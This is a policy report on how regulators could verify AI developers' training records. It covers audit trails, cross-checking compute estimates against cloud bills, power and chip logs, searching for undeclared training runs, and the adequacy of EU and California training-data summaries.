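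The SEC (1997) described optical storage as recording data in a "non-rewriteable, non-erasable format", known as write-once storage. For years, the rule required firms that kept electronic records to use this format. Since 2023 they have been able to use an audit trail instead. The system may then allow changes, but it must log every modification and deletion with the date, the time and, where applicable, the person responsible. It must also be able to re-create the original.

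Brokers had complained that write-once systems were expensive and served no purpose except compliance. The SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) largely accepts the complaint. It describes write-once copies as static snapshots that are harder to search than the firms' working systems, and acknowledges SEC staff normally take records from the working systems. Staff ask for the write-once copy when they suspect that someone has altered a record.

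Several commenters wanted a looser rule that required only "appropriate systems and controls" to keep records authentic. The SEC refused because such a rule describes how a firm should design its system but sets no testable outcome. With an audit trail, an examiner can ask for the original version of a changed record and see whether the system produces it. The European Code's commitment to protect documentation from unintended alterations resembles the wording the SEC rejected.

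Two details of the rule would matter if legislators copied it for AI developers. The audit trail covers only the final versions of records that the law requires. A broker can change its daily list of trades throughout the day without keeping a trail, because the law requires only the finished list. If a law on training runs required only a summary of test results, the trail would start with the summary and wouldn't show earlier changes to the raw results. The SEC also dropped a proposal that the trail always name an individual, after a commenter pointed out that the actor is often an automated process. If AI agents write most of a developer's code, many entries might name no person.

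Unlike a commitment, write-once storage and audit trails preserve the record itself. But an examiner has to trust the firm or contractor that runs the storage. The rule partly addresses this by requiring written promises. SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) explains that either an outside party or a senior executive must promise to give the SEC the records if the firm fails to. A cloud provider that stores them must promise to help the SEC gain access and not to obstruct it. SIFMA, the brokers' trade association, wants to abolish the duty on outside providers. InvestmentNews' *SIFMA urges SEC to modernize recordkeeping rules for broker-dealers and RIAs* reports its argument that the SEC has rarely, if ever, used a provider to reach a broker's documents. That may be true, but a firm that knows the SEC could go to its provider has less to gain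 by withholding or destroying its own copy.

None of these safeguards helps with a message that never enters the system. The rule covers communications relating to a broker's "business as such", and firms and regulators have struggled to decide what that includes. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reports that the SEC's agenda for October includes a proposal to clarify or remove the phrase, following a crackdown on business messages sent outside recorded channels. A law that required developers to keep "records of a training run" would raise the same question about engineers' chats.

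### Who else has a copy

A developer does not control every record of its training runs, even without commitments or special storage. The table covers the case where nobody has deposited hashes.

| Record | Who else may hold a copy | Could the developer alone alter it? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss curves | Usually nobody; a monitoring company, if the developer uses a hosted service | Yes, unless a hosted copy exists |
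| Job logs | The cloud provider or computing centre, on a rented cluster | Yes on its own cluster; on a rented one, only its own copy |
| Checkpoints | Usually nobody until release; then anyone who downloaded them | Yes before release, though a changed checkpoint may no longer fit the ones around it |
| Code history | The hosting company; engineers with copies on their machines | Not unnoticed, if others compare copies, because common version-control software chains each change to the last by hash |
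| Cloud bills | The provider, the bank, both companies' financial auditors | Only its own copy |
| Power data | The electricity supplier; the landlord of a rented data centre | Only its own readings |
| Emails and chats | Recipients, the mail or chat provider | Internal ones perhaps; not the copies of outside recipients |

Loss curves and checkpoints describe the training most closely, but they are also the records that a developer is most likely to hold alone. The evidence that outsiders hold is better for showing how much computing took place and when. If a developer owns its chips and data centres, fewer outsiders have such evidence, perhaps only the electricity supplier and the companies that sold it the equipment.

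Agreement between records held by different parties is much stronger evidence than a single convincing document, which is easy to change if nobody compares it with anything. Suppose a developer trained a model for 70 days on a rented cluster but gives an inspector a job log that covers only 50. The provider's bill covers 70 days, messages sent to its support desk on day 63 mention a failed machine, and the bank has a record of the last payment. For the shorter log to survive a comparison, several companies would have to falsify their own books for the developer, and their employees would have to stay silent. Each extra party might refuse or report the request.

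Agreement among the developer's own files is weaker evidence than a match with an outside record, and it is probably getting weaker as AI models make it easy to produce large amounts of plausible text. An inspector should give one matching supplier bill more weight than a hundred consistent internal reports.

A disagreement between records does not prove dishonesty. The Apertus team's two chip-hour figures, both reported honestly, differ by almost half because only the larger includes overheads. A cloud bill would be closer to the larger figure, so an inspector who saw only the smaller one in the developer's report might suspect a concealed run.

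### Records that were false from the start

Commitments, write-once storage and audit trails protect a record only after it enters the system. If someone enters a false record, these methods preserve it, and its unbroken history may make it look more credible.

Early commitment still makes some lies harder, because a developer often cannot tell which records will matter. A test result from March may look unremarkable until an incident in September makes it important. If the developer lodged a root in March, any edit made in September will show. To mislead the inspector without such an edit, the developer would have had to guess in March that the test would matter and falsify the result before lodging the root.

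Commitments do little to verify reported training compute, because a company that wants to stay below the threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations knows before the run begins which number it would like to report. An inspector needs evidence from someone else, such as a cloud provider's usage data.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the numbers a developer reports could reveal that a run was partly invented. They gave several statistical detectors the step-by-step measurements from honest and fabricated runs, and none distinguished the two much better than chance. The detectors did catch some other kinds of misconduct, including training on corrupted labels. Only re-running randomly chosen parts of the training from committed checkpoints caught the fabricated runs. The models were tiny, but the limitation seems likely to apply to large ones too, since the detectors use only what the developer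 chooses to report.

Engineers can also provide evidence that a record was false when written, because a large run involves many of them and some would know that the log did not match their work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to be effective and notes that they have strong precedent.

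### Logs signed by the chips

If chips kept their own logs, the developer would no longer be the only author of the most detailed records. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how this might work. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly pauses the chip, copies the part of the model held in its memory to the developer's storage, and computes a hash of the copy. The firmware then either stores the hash on the chip, in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it with the chip's private key and sends it to a server that the inspectors trust. In the second case, the chip resumes work only after the server confirms receipt.

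Inspectors later select chips at random, read the hashes and ask the developer for the matching parameters and the training transcript that produced them. The developer must then account for what was in the chip's memory, regardless of what its own logs contain.

Shavit also calculates how many chips an inspector would have to examine. In one example, a company with 100,000 chips secretly trains a model using twice the permitted threshold of about 10^25 operations. Only snapshots from the second half of the run are evidence of a breach. Spread over a year, that half would occupy at least 314 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A chip that saves a snapshot every ten days on average has a 95 per cent chance of saving at least one in a month.

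Chance that one inspected chip holds evidence: 314 ÷ 100,000 × 0.95 = 0.298 per cent

Chance that 771 inspected chips all lack it: (1 − 0.00298)^771 = 10 per cent

Inspecting 771 chips a year would give a 90 per cent chance of finding the run within 30 days of its end. For a world stock of 10 million such chips, inspectors would need to check about 77,000 a year.

The calculation assumes that the logging works on every chip, and Shavit describes the proposal as a high-level design with unsolved problems. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. The firmware cannot reliably distinguish training from other heavy computation, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that the developer agreed to have monitored. An owner also has unlimited physical access to its chips, so the plan includes inspections for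 signs of tampering. Scher and Thiergart identify the private key as the main weakness in a related scheme, in which chips report their own location, because anyone who extracted the key could send false reports. A signed log would have the same weakness.

Estimates of when such hardware could be ready vary widely. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. They were more hopeful about attaching a secure processor to an existing AI chip, perhaps in an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. They thought engineers could probably design and test a version in less than two years. Their report assumes strong political support, so that estimate starts from when someone commits to the work.

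The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief from June 2025, reports that experts disagree about whether rival states could use hardware to verify each other's claims. Some expected production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while others thought it impossible. A domestic regulator faces an easier task, since few companies can attack a chip with a government's resources. The board expects sophisticated on-chip methods to take a few years to develop and install widely, and suggests beginning with cryptographic audit trails, self-reporting or both.

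## Checking the declared compute and looking for unrecorded runs

Until AI chips can log their own activity, an inspector has to check a developer's compute figure by calculation. The figure should roughly match two estimates, one based on the model and one on the hardware that trained it. Electricity and cloud bills offer some outside evidence. These checks cover only declared runs. To find out whether the developer left one out, an inspector has to account for the time of every chip the developer owns or rents.

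### Two estimates for one run

The first estimate starts from the model. For each token it reads in training, a language model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or two operations. Working out how to change the parameters takes roughly four more. For a whole run this gives:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta published both inputs for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, so this older model is still a useful example. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

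6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.79 × 10^25 operations

The second estimate starts from the hardware:

Training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation matters because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60 per cent as the usual range for language models. Meta used up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and its model card puts the total at 30.84 million chip-hours, equal to about 78 days on the whole cluster. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and Meta reported utilisation of 38 to 43 per cent. At 40 per cent:

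30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.40 = 4.39 × 10^25 operations

The hardware estimate is 16 per cent higher, partly because the short formula ignores the work of relating each token to the others in a long text. Erben and colleagues cite a more detailed count, 4.06 × 10^25, that includes this work. The rest of the difference may come from restarts and other interruptions, which would add to Meta's chip-hours without training the model.

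In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so the formula should count only those. If a model has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion for each token, an auditor who enters the larger number will overestimate the compute fifteenfold. The auditor also needs to know which number format the developer used in each phase, because chips typically work twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

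The first formula can be badly wrong for reinforcement learning, because a model may use far more computation producing examples than learning from them. Erben and colleagues describe an extreme case, the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and only 10^11 to learn from it. An estimate based on the learning alone would miss more than 99 per cent of the computation. The hardware estimate would include all of it, as long as the developer controlled the chips.

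### How far honest estimates can differ

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 estimates in a public database and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They also cite earlier work in which the methods differed by at most a factor of two. They recommend that developers report both estimates and that regulators use an average to decide whether a model exceeds the threshold, but they specify the geometric mean in the main text and the harmonic mean in the annex. A regulator that adopted the method would have to choose between them. For estimates of 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25, the geometric mean is just above the EU threshold of 10^25 and the harmonic mean is just below it.

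Erben and colleagues would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten between the estimates as evidence of non-compliance. That is far above the largest gap they consider normal. Suppose a developer's hardware figures imply 5 × 10^25 operations and its model figures imply 9 × 10^24. The gap is less than sixfold, but only the first figure is above the EU threshold. An auditor should ask for an explanation long before the gap reaches a factor of ten, and a factor of two seems a sensible place to start.

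To make such checks possible, Erben and colleagues say that providers should keep five kinds of documentation:

- the specifications of the cluster used in each training phase
- utilisation rates, both measured and predicted from smaller experiments
- the method of estimating compute and its assumptions
- the length of the training
- the model's architecture, including the number of parameters and which of them are active

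The list omits the number of training tokens, which the first formula needs and the main text asks for. The main text calls for utilisation logs covering the whole run, but later suggests that regulators accept averages. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, something fails about every half hour, and Erben and colleagues consider a separate log for each chip unwieldy to submit. Averages may be enough for a routine report, but the developer should still keep the logs, because nobody can check an average without them.

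Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the two estimates does not detect fraud, even with a full set of documents, because the developer supplies the inputs to both.

The two estimates are also not fully independent. Developers normally calculate utilisation from the number of tokens the model processes per second, so a false token count can produce a matching false utilisation rate. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 28.8 trillion tokens, using 10,000 chips for 50 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40 per cent utilisation. If the developer halves both the token count and the utilisation rate in its report, both compute estimates fall by half and still agree.

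| | True figures | Declared figures |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 28.8 trillion | 14.4 trillion |
| Utilisation | 40% | 20% |
| Estimate from the model | 1.73 × 10^25 | 8.64 × 10^24 |
| Estimate from the hardware | 1.73 × 10^25 | 8.64 × 10^24 |

The declared estimates agree perfectly and put the model below the EU threshold. A utilisation rate of 20 per cent is low but within the usual range. An auditor with access to the cluster could run the training software on it for an hour and measure the utilisation. Without access, the auditor would have to predict the rate the software should have achieved. The working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists that kind of prediction among the problems that still need research.

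### Electricity and cloud bills

Energy use gives an auditor a third estimate. At the H100's rated maximum of 700 watts, Meta's 30.84 million chip-hours would use about 21.6 gigawatt-hours, not counting cooling, networking and the rest of the servers. An auditor can also estimate chip-hours from a meter reading. If a data centre used 40 gigawatt-hours and each chip drew 1.1 kilowatts, including its share of the overheads, the total would be about 36 million chip-hours. At 1.4 kilowatts, it would be about 29 million. The method could therefore expose a developer that declared only half its chip-hours, but probably not one that left out a tenth.

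The energy figure that EU providers must document comes from the developer, as the declared compute does, so it is not an independent check. The electricity supplier's bill is independent, but it usually covers the whole site and does not separate training from other work.

Cloud providers hold more detailed records of the chips they rent out. They already record which hardware each customer rents and for how many hours, because they need this for billing. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers could act as record keepers for regulators, much as banks do for transactions, and that customers would find it very difficult or impossible to alter these records.

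In the example above, the bill would confirm 12 million chip-hours but would not show whether utilisation was 20 or 40 per cent. Some providers could also help check utilisation, because they collect data on power consumption and network traffic to maintain the service, and some record how busy each chip is. A customer could disguise its activity in these measurements by changing how its software runs, though this would probably slow the software down. Providers normally cannot see the customer's code or data, so they could not confirm the token count.

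The same measurements might show what kind of work a customer was doing. Heim and colleagues report that software trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs could distinguish ten model designs with 95 per cent accuracy. They doubt this result would hold in commercial data centres, where hardware and software vary more. Even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

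A European regulator may have trouble getting these records from cloud providers. Erben and colleagues find it unclear whether the AI Act gives officials the authority to demand them, and about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe. They suggest a voluntary arrangement in which a developer asks its provider for the usage data and submits it as proof. This would help honest developers demonstrate compliance, but a dishonest developer could decline, or use several providers and submit records from only some of them.

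These records lose much of their value when the developer and the cloud provider are the same company. An independent provider wants to charge for every hour and has its own accounts to keep accurate. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on its own cluster, so no outside company billed it for the chip-hours. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply to companies that supply their own computing. That would ensure that the records exist, but the company keeping them would have a reason to falsify them. Close partnerships are an intermediate case, since a provider that has invested heavily in a developer may be reluctant to expose it.

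### What counts as training compute

Even if all the records are accurate, the developer and the auditor can disagree about the total compute, because there is no settled rule on which computation counts toward a model. The table shows an invented project in which a developer uses an existing "teacher" model to write training text for a new one.

| Part of the project | Operations | Running total |
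|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 8 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 |
| Generating text with the teacher model | 3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Failed branches | 4 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Training the teacher model | 6 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Recomputation | 1 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^25 |

Failed branches are versions the developer trained and then abandoned. Recomputation here means the software discards intermediate results to save memory and calculates them again when it needs them.

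The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, takes the narrowest view. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) summarises the Forum's guidance as counting only end-to-end training and leaving out recomputation and discarded branches. Under that rule the developer could declare 8 × 10^24 operations.

Erben and colleagues also start from the final model. They count computation that directly updates its parameters, or that produces training material specific to the model's current state, as reinforcement learning does. They leave out failed branches because, they argue, the lessons benefit the field in general. They also leave out computation that generates text that could train other models. The developer in the example could again leave out the computation that generated the teacher's text and declare about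 8 × 10^24.

European law suggests a larger total. The AI Act's preamble counts compute used for activities intended to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, including synthetic data generation. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines have to be read alongside that wording, and doing so would bring the total to at least 1.1 × 10^25, above the threshold. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that their recommendation conflicts with this. They defend the exclusion partly on practical grounds, because an auditor often cannot tell which model wrote a piece of text and a developer may generate a hundred answers to keep one.

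Casper and colleagues would count everything in the table, for a total of 2.2 × 10^25. They argue that narrow rules give developers a reason to move work into whichever category is exempt. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure excluded the cost of training R1, another DeepSeek model from which V3 partly learned. Casper and colleagues allow some exceptions, such as work done only to reduce risks to society, and models or data that others have released for free. They suggest that regulators may still want to count free models or data if the developer itself released them shortly before the project began.

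The broad rule closes more loopholes but is harder to apply. A company may use the same failed experiment to design three later models, and an auditor would then have to decide whether to count the experiment once, count it three times, or divide it among the models. Casper and colleagues accept that some such cases will remain ambiguous.

The choice of definition determines whether an auditor can call a declaration false. In the example, a declaration of 8 × 10^24 is correct under the industry's rule and the one that Erben and colleagues recommend, but wrong under the wording of the AI Act's preamble and the rule that Casper and colleagues propose. If the law does not say which rule applies, the auditor can check the arithmetic but cannot fault the developer for choosing the smallest total. Even with an honest declaration, the job logs would cover almost three times the declared compute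 if all the work took place on the developer's own chips.

An itemised report would solve much of this problem. Casper and colleagues propose that developers list each activity, its estimated compute and the reason for any exemption, in a form that outsiders can audit. The auditor could then compare each line with the job logs, and regulators in different countries could add up the lines that count under their own laws. Erben and colleagues would let developers leave out minor techniques that together make up less than 20 per cent of the total. This would reduce paperwork, but the omitted compute could matter near a threshold. A developer that itemised 9 × 10^24 operations and left out almost a fifth of the total would have used about 1.1 × 10^25, enough to cross a threshold of 10^25.

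### Accounting for every chip-hour

An itemised report can still omit an entire run. To look for an omitted run, an inspector can add up the chip-hours in all the declared jobs and compare the sum with the total available, much as drug manufacturers compare a batch's expected and actual yield. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls this "compute accounting" and explains how a developer could use it to prove that it has not trained a model above some threshold. The developer would show that none of its workloads contributed to such a run and that together they used the full capacity of its data centres.

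In practice some time will always be unexplained. Take a developer with 200,000 chips over 90 days:

Available time: 200,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours = 432 million chip-hours

Unexplained time at 5 per cent: 21.6 million chip-hours

With a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and 40 per cent utilisation, the unexplained time would be enough for:

21.6 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.40 = 3.1 × 10^25 operations

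This is three times the EU threshold and about four-fifths of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, by the first formula. An audit that accounted for 95 per cent of the developer's activity could therefore miss a model that the law presumes to pose systemic risk.

To rule out a run above 10^25 operations, the inspector would have to reduce the unexplained time to 6.9 million chip-hours, or 1.6 per cent of the developer's time in the quarter. If the hidden run used 8-bit numbers at twice the speed, the limit would be 0.8 per cent. A developer could also spread the run over a year, using 0.4 per cent of its time each quarter, so the inspector should carry unexplained hours forward from one period to the next. The 10^26 threshold in the US state laws is easier to check, because a run that size at 16-bit speed would take 16 per cent of the developer's time in the quarter.

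Honest developers have far more than 1.6 per cent of their chip time to explain. For Apertus, the Swiss model, overheads such as failures and downtime made up almost a third of the estimated total. An inspector can't accept "downtime" without evidence, because a developer could hide a run under that label. Repair records and orders for replacement parts would support some of the claim. Power readings would help too, since an idle chip draws much less electricity than a busy one.

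Developers could also exaggerate how long their declared jobs took. If a run took 30 days and the developer reports 40, it has ten days of chip time for something else. A developer trying to keep a declared run below a threshold has the opposite incentive, to make the run look smaller. Inspectors should do both checks on the same records, because extra chip-hours that help conceal one run will raise the hardware estimate for another, unless the developer also claims an implausibly low utilisation rate.

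Chips that answer users' questions are another large item in the accounts. Their workload varies with demand, which leaves plenty of spare capacity at night. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting these chips by putting them in groups of 128, with fast connections within each group and a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection could still send text to users but would be too slow for efficient training across many groups, so an inspector could worry less about unexplained hours on those chips. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, but warn that better methods of training across distant machines make it riskier to exclude small groups of chips.

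For the remaining chips, inspectors could re-run a sample of the declared jobs to check that they were genuine. Scher and Thiergart note that rival states would first need a data centre that both sides trusted with the code and data.

A fast power meter could detect a sign of training that a monthly bill does not show. Large-scale training alternates about once a second between heavy calculation and a quieter phase in which the chips exchange results, so the site's power consumption rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. The method requires at least two power readings per second but no access to the developer's chips.

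In simulations, the software detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step worked well, hiding training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the software still detected at least 87 per cent of these runs. In small training experiments, this method also required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same result.

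These results are promising, but all the power data came from simulations rather than a real data centre, and the software can mistake other work with a similar rhythm for training. In the simulated data centres, one main job used 90 per cent of the AI power, and several small training runs shared another 5 per cent as background. The software had to work out whether the main job was training. The method is therefore poorly suited to finding a hidden run that uses 5 per cent of a site's power, which might look like part of the background. The meter would be most useful at a site whose owner claims to do no large-scale training.

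### Clusters the inspector does not know about

Reconciliation covers only the chips on the inspector's list. A developer could account for every hour at its declared data centres and still train another model elsewhere. Baker and colleagues say inspectors have to verify separately that the known data centres are fully accounted for and that nobody has a hidden one.

The hidden cluster need not be large. At 40 per cent utilisation, about 3,200 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second could perform 10^25 operations in 90 days. A company could rent 800 chips from each of four cloud providers, none of which would see a run of that size. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to report usage in a standard form that regulators can combine. They also want providers to verify the identity of large customers, as banks do, though customers can falsify much of the identifying information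 that providers now collect.

Governments could require owners to declare their clusters instead. President Biden's executive order set the reporting threshold at a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to 100,000 of the chips in the examples above. A cluster half that size would have been exempt, even though it could perform 10^25 operations in less than six days at 40 per cent utilisation.

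Erben and colleagues suggest mapping large clusters using company announcements, mandatory reports and sales records from chip vendors. They would also use satellite images and energy data to help find undeclared clusters, but only when a high-risk company is suspected of persistent fraud. Protected reports from employees could reveal sites that these methods miss.

Officials could also look for signs of a hidden run in a finished model. Larger training runs generally produce better models, so a model that performs much better than expected from its declared compute might deserve investigation. Erben and colleagues propose this as a way to check both declared and undeclared runs. The check requires access to the model, so it would miss one that a company used only internally. It would also cast suspicion on developers that had found more efficient methods or trained a small model on the output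 of a much larger one.

Scher and Thiergart think tracking the chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, whereas a determined government could hide a building or divide a run among several ordinary-looking ones. Inspectors would record the chips' initial locations in a register, then use visits and security cameras to make sure the chips stayed there. New chips could be added when they left the factory. For chips already sold, the register would have to start with owners' reports and what inspectors could find, so a chip hidden at the start might never appear on it.

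## Checking what data a model was trained on

Tracking a developer's chips can show how much computation it could have done, but not what text the chips processed. To find that out, an inspector has to start from the developer's data records, which may range from an exact list of files to a page of general description. Tests on the finished model can then contradict some of these records.

### What a usable manifest contains

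A data manifest should name every dataset in the run, with its source, licence and collection dates. It should describe how the developer filtered the text and removed duplicates, and give each dataset's share of the training mix and the order in which the data was used in training. It should also include a hash of every file.

Some of these entries are of little use alone. The page at a web address may have changed since the developer copied it, so the inspector also needs the saved copy and its hash. A description of a filter is hard to verify unless the developer also kept the filtering software and a sample of the unfiltered text. With both, the inspector can run the software on the sample and check whether it removes the same documents.

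The proportions allow a simple reconciliation. Suppose a manifest lists 9 trillion tokens of web text, which the model read once, 1 trillion tokens of code, which it read twice, and 0.2 trillion tokens of books, which it read five times:

9 trillion + (2 × 1 trillion) + (5 × 0.2 trillion) = 12 trillion tokens

If the manifest lists 12 trillion tokens and the training logs show 13 trillion, 1 trillion came from sources missing from the manifest. To hide the gap, the developer would also have to falsify the token count in the logs, which would lower the compute estimate based on the model.

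Even a manifest this detailed omits the developer's reasons for choosing the data. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that knowing what a dataset contains gives little insight into those reasons. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own web crawlers, programs that collect web pages, and outsiders do not know how these programs choose which pages to fetch. Orr also warns that developers who document a dataset afterwards tend to make an improvised process look orderly. Developers could avoid some of this by having their software write the manifest as it prepares the data, and by recording which sources they rejected and why.

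The public summaries required by the EU and by California's AB 2013 contain much less:

| Manifest entry | EU public summary | California AB 2013 summary |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Names of large public datasets; the most heavily crawled web domains; general descriptions of the rest | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Licence | Whether the provider has licensed data from rights holders | Whether the developer bought or licensed data, and whether any is under copyright |
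| Collection date | Period of crawling | Period of collection |
| Filters | Steps to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content | Whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why |
| Deduplication | No separate entry | Only as part of cleaning |
| Proportions | A broad size band for each type of data | Number of data points, which may be a range |
| Order of use | None | Date of first use |
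| File hashes | None | None |

The EU intended its public summaries of training data to be general. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* quotes the AI Act's preamble, under which the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and take account of trade secrets. The template's middle size band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. For a model with 100 billion parameters, that would imply between 6 × 10^20 and 6 × 10^24 operations, so an inspector could not use the band to check a compute figure.

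An inspector could still test some of the entries. If a developer answers "no" to a question about user data or synthetic data, a single internal document could prove the answer false. An inspector can download a public dataset that the summary names and test the model on it. If the summary names the crawler, a website's owner can search the site's server logs for its visits. Those logs would show that the developer collected the pages, though not that it trained on them. But nobody could use a summary to confirm that its list of sources is complete or to find out how much weight each source had.

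### How developers have filled in the summaries

The first systematic study of the EU summaries found very few to assess. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) divided the template into 242 questions, such as whether the provider had given a contact address. They gave each question a full mark, half a mark or nothing, and weighted the important questions more heavily. They then averaged the marks into two grades, one for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (whether readers can find and understand it).

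| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | B+ | A |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | B+ | C+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Microsoft had not labelled its document a public summary, but Blankvoort and colleagues graded it because it closely resembled the template. Microsoft answered a question about the use of public data by stating that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

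These grades measure how well a developer filled in the form. The evaluators worked from published documents and could not compare them with the commercial models' training data. The scoring also skips questions that do not apply, so a developer that falsely denies using synthetic data avoids several follow-up questions on which a truthful developer can lose marks.

In January 2026 the team found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), the team's article for Tech Policy Press that March, argues that well-funded companies could do what small open-source teams had already done. It suggests the companies were taking advantage of the year between when the duty took effect and when enforcement would begin. The later deadline for older models may also explain some of the missing summaries.

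Many more developers had published summaries by the time the Commission could impose fines. Two of the study's authors work at the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* refers to summaries from Anthropic and Mistral, and its later page, *GPAI Training Transparency*, puts the number found at 80. But the summaries still contain little detail. The template has a field for the domains a developer crawled, yet as of August the lab had found no provider that named specific websites. Mistral had also left out the names of its crawlers, so site owners could not search their logs for them.

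The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, the Commission sent questions about training data and copyright to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) seems to use the same figure for all the requests, including some about safety. The Commission did not name the recipients.

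The Californian disclosures are no more specific. Mondaq separately compared the statements from OpenAI and Anthropic and found that neither company identified a single dataset. Both listed general categories, such as public information, synthetic data, and data from partners and users. OpenAI said its data included material that "may be protected by copyright", which would be true of almost any large collection of web text.

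It is unclear how much more California can demand. AB 2013 has no penalties of its own, so the attorney general would have to rely on the state's Unfair Competition Law. xAI has challenged the act as compelled speech and a taking of trade secrets. A federal judge refused to suspend it in March 2026 because the company had described its trade secrets only in general terms, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the appeal judges also seemed sceptical of the challenge at a hearing on 18 November. They had published no decision by 28 November, and the disclosure duty remained in force (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

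### What happened when lawyers inspected the data

Copyright lawsuits have given outsiders a closer look at training data than either of these laws have. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and attached to its complaint 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing passages from its articles. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had used deceptive prompts to obtain them. The passages were good evidence that OpenAI had trained on those articles, but they did not show how many others it had used or which datasets contained them.

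The Times and other newspapers searched OpenAI's training data to find out what it contained. In autumn 2024 OpenAI gave their lawyers and experts two virtual machines (computers simulated in a data centre) for the searches. The newspapers' lawyers told the court in a letter on 20 November that the team had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of the month. They also reported that on 14 November OpenAI engineers had erased the programs and search results on one of the machines.

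OpenAI recovered most of the material, but not the folder structure and file names. The newspapers' lawyers argued that without these, they could not use the recovered files to determine where OpenAI had used the articles to build its models. They said they had no reason to believe OpenAI had erased anything deliberately. OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the newspapers had requested, and said there was no reason to think any files were actually lost. A manifest listing every file's hash and original location might have prevented the dispute, because the experts could have hashed each recovered article and looked up where it had been stored.

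A related case, brought by the Authors Guild and individual writers, concerns data that OpenAI no longer has. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, lists two collections of books, Books1 and Books2, which had 12 billion and 55 billion tokens and each made up 8 per cent of the training mix. The paper does not name the books. OpenAI told the plaintiffs' lawyers that it had deleted both collections in mid-2022 because it was no longer using them. The plaintiffs suspect that the books came from a pirate library.

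The published table therefore gave the size and weight of these datasets but didn't show whether they included a particular book. The authors turned to the company's internal messages. In November 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to hand over communications about the deletion, including some with its lawyers. OpenAI said it would appeal. Such messages may show why the company deleted the files, but they are much less useful than a list of titles for checking which books the datasets contained.

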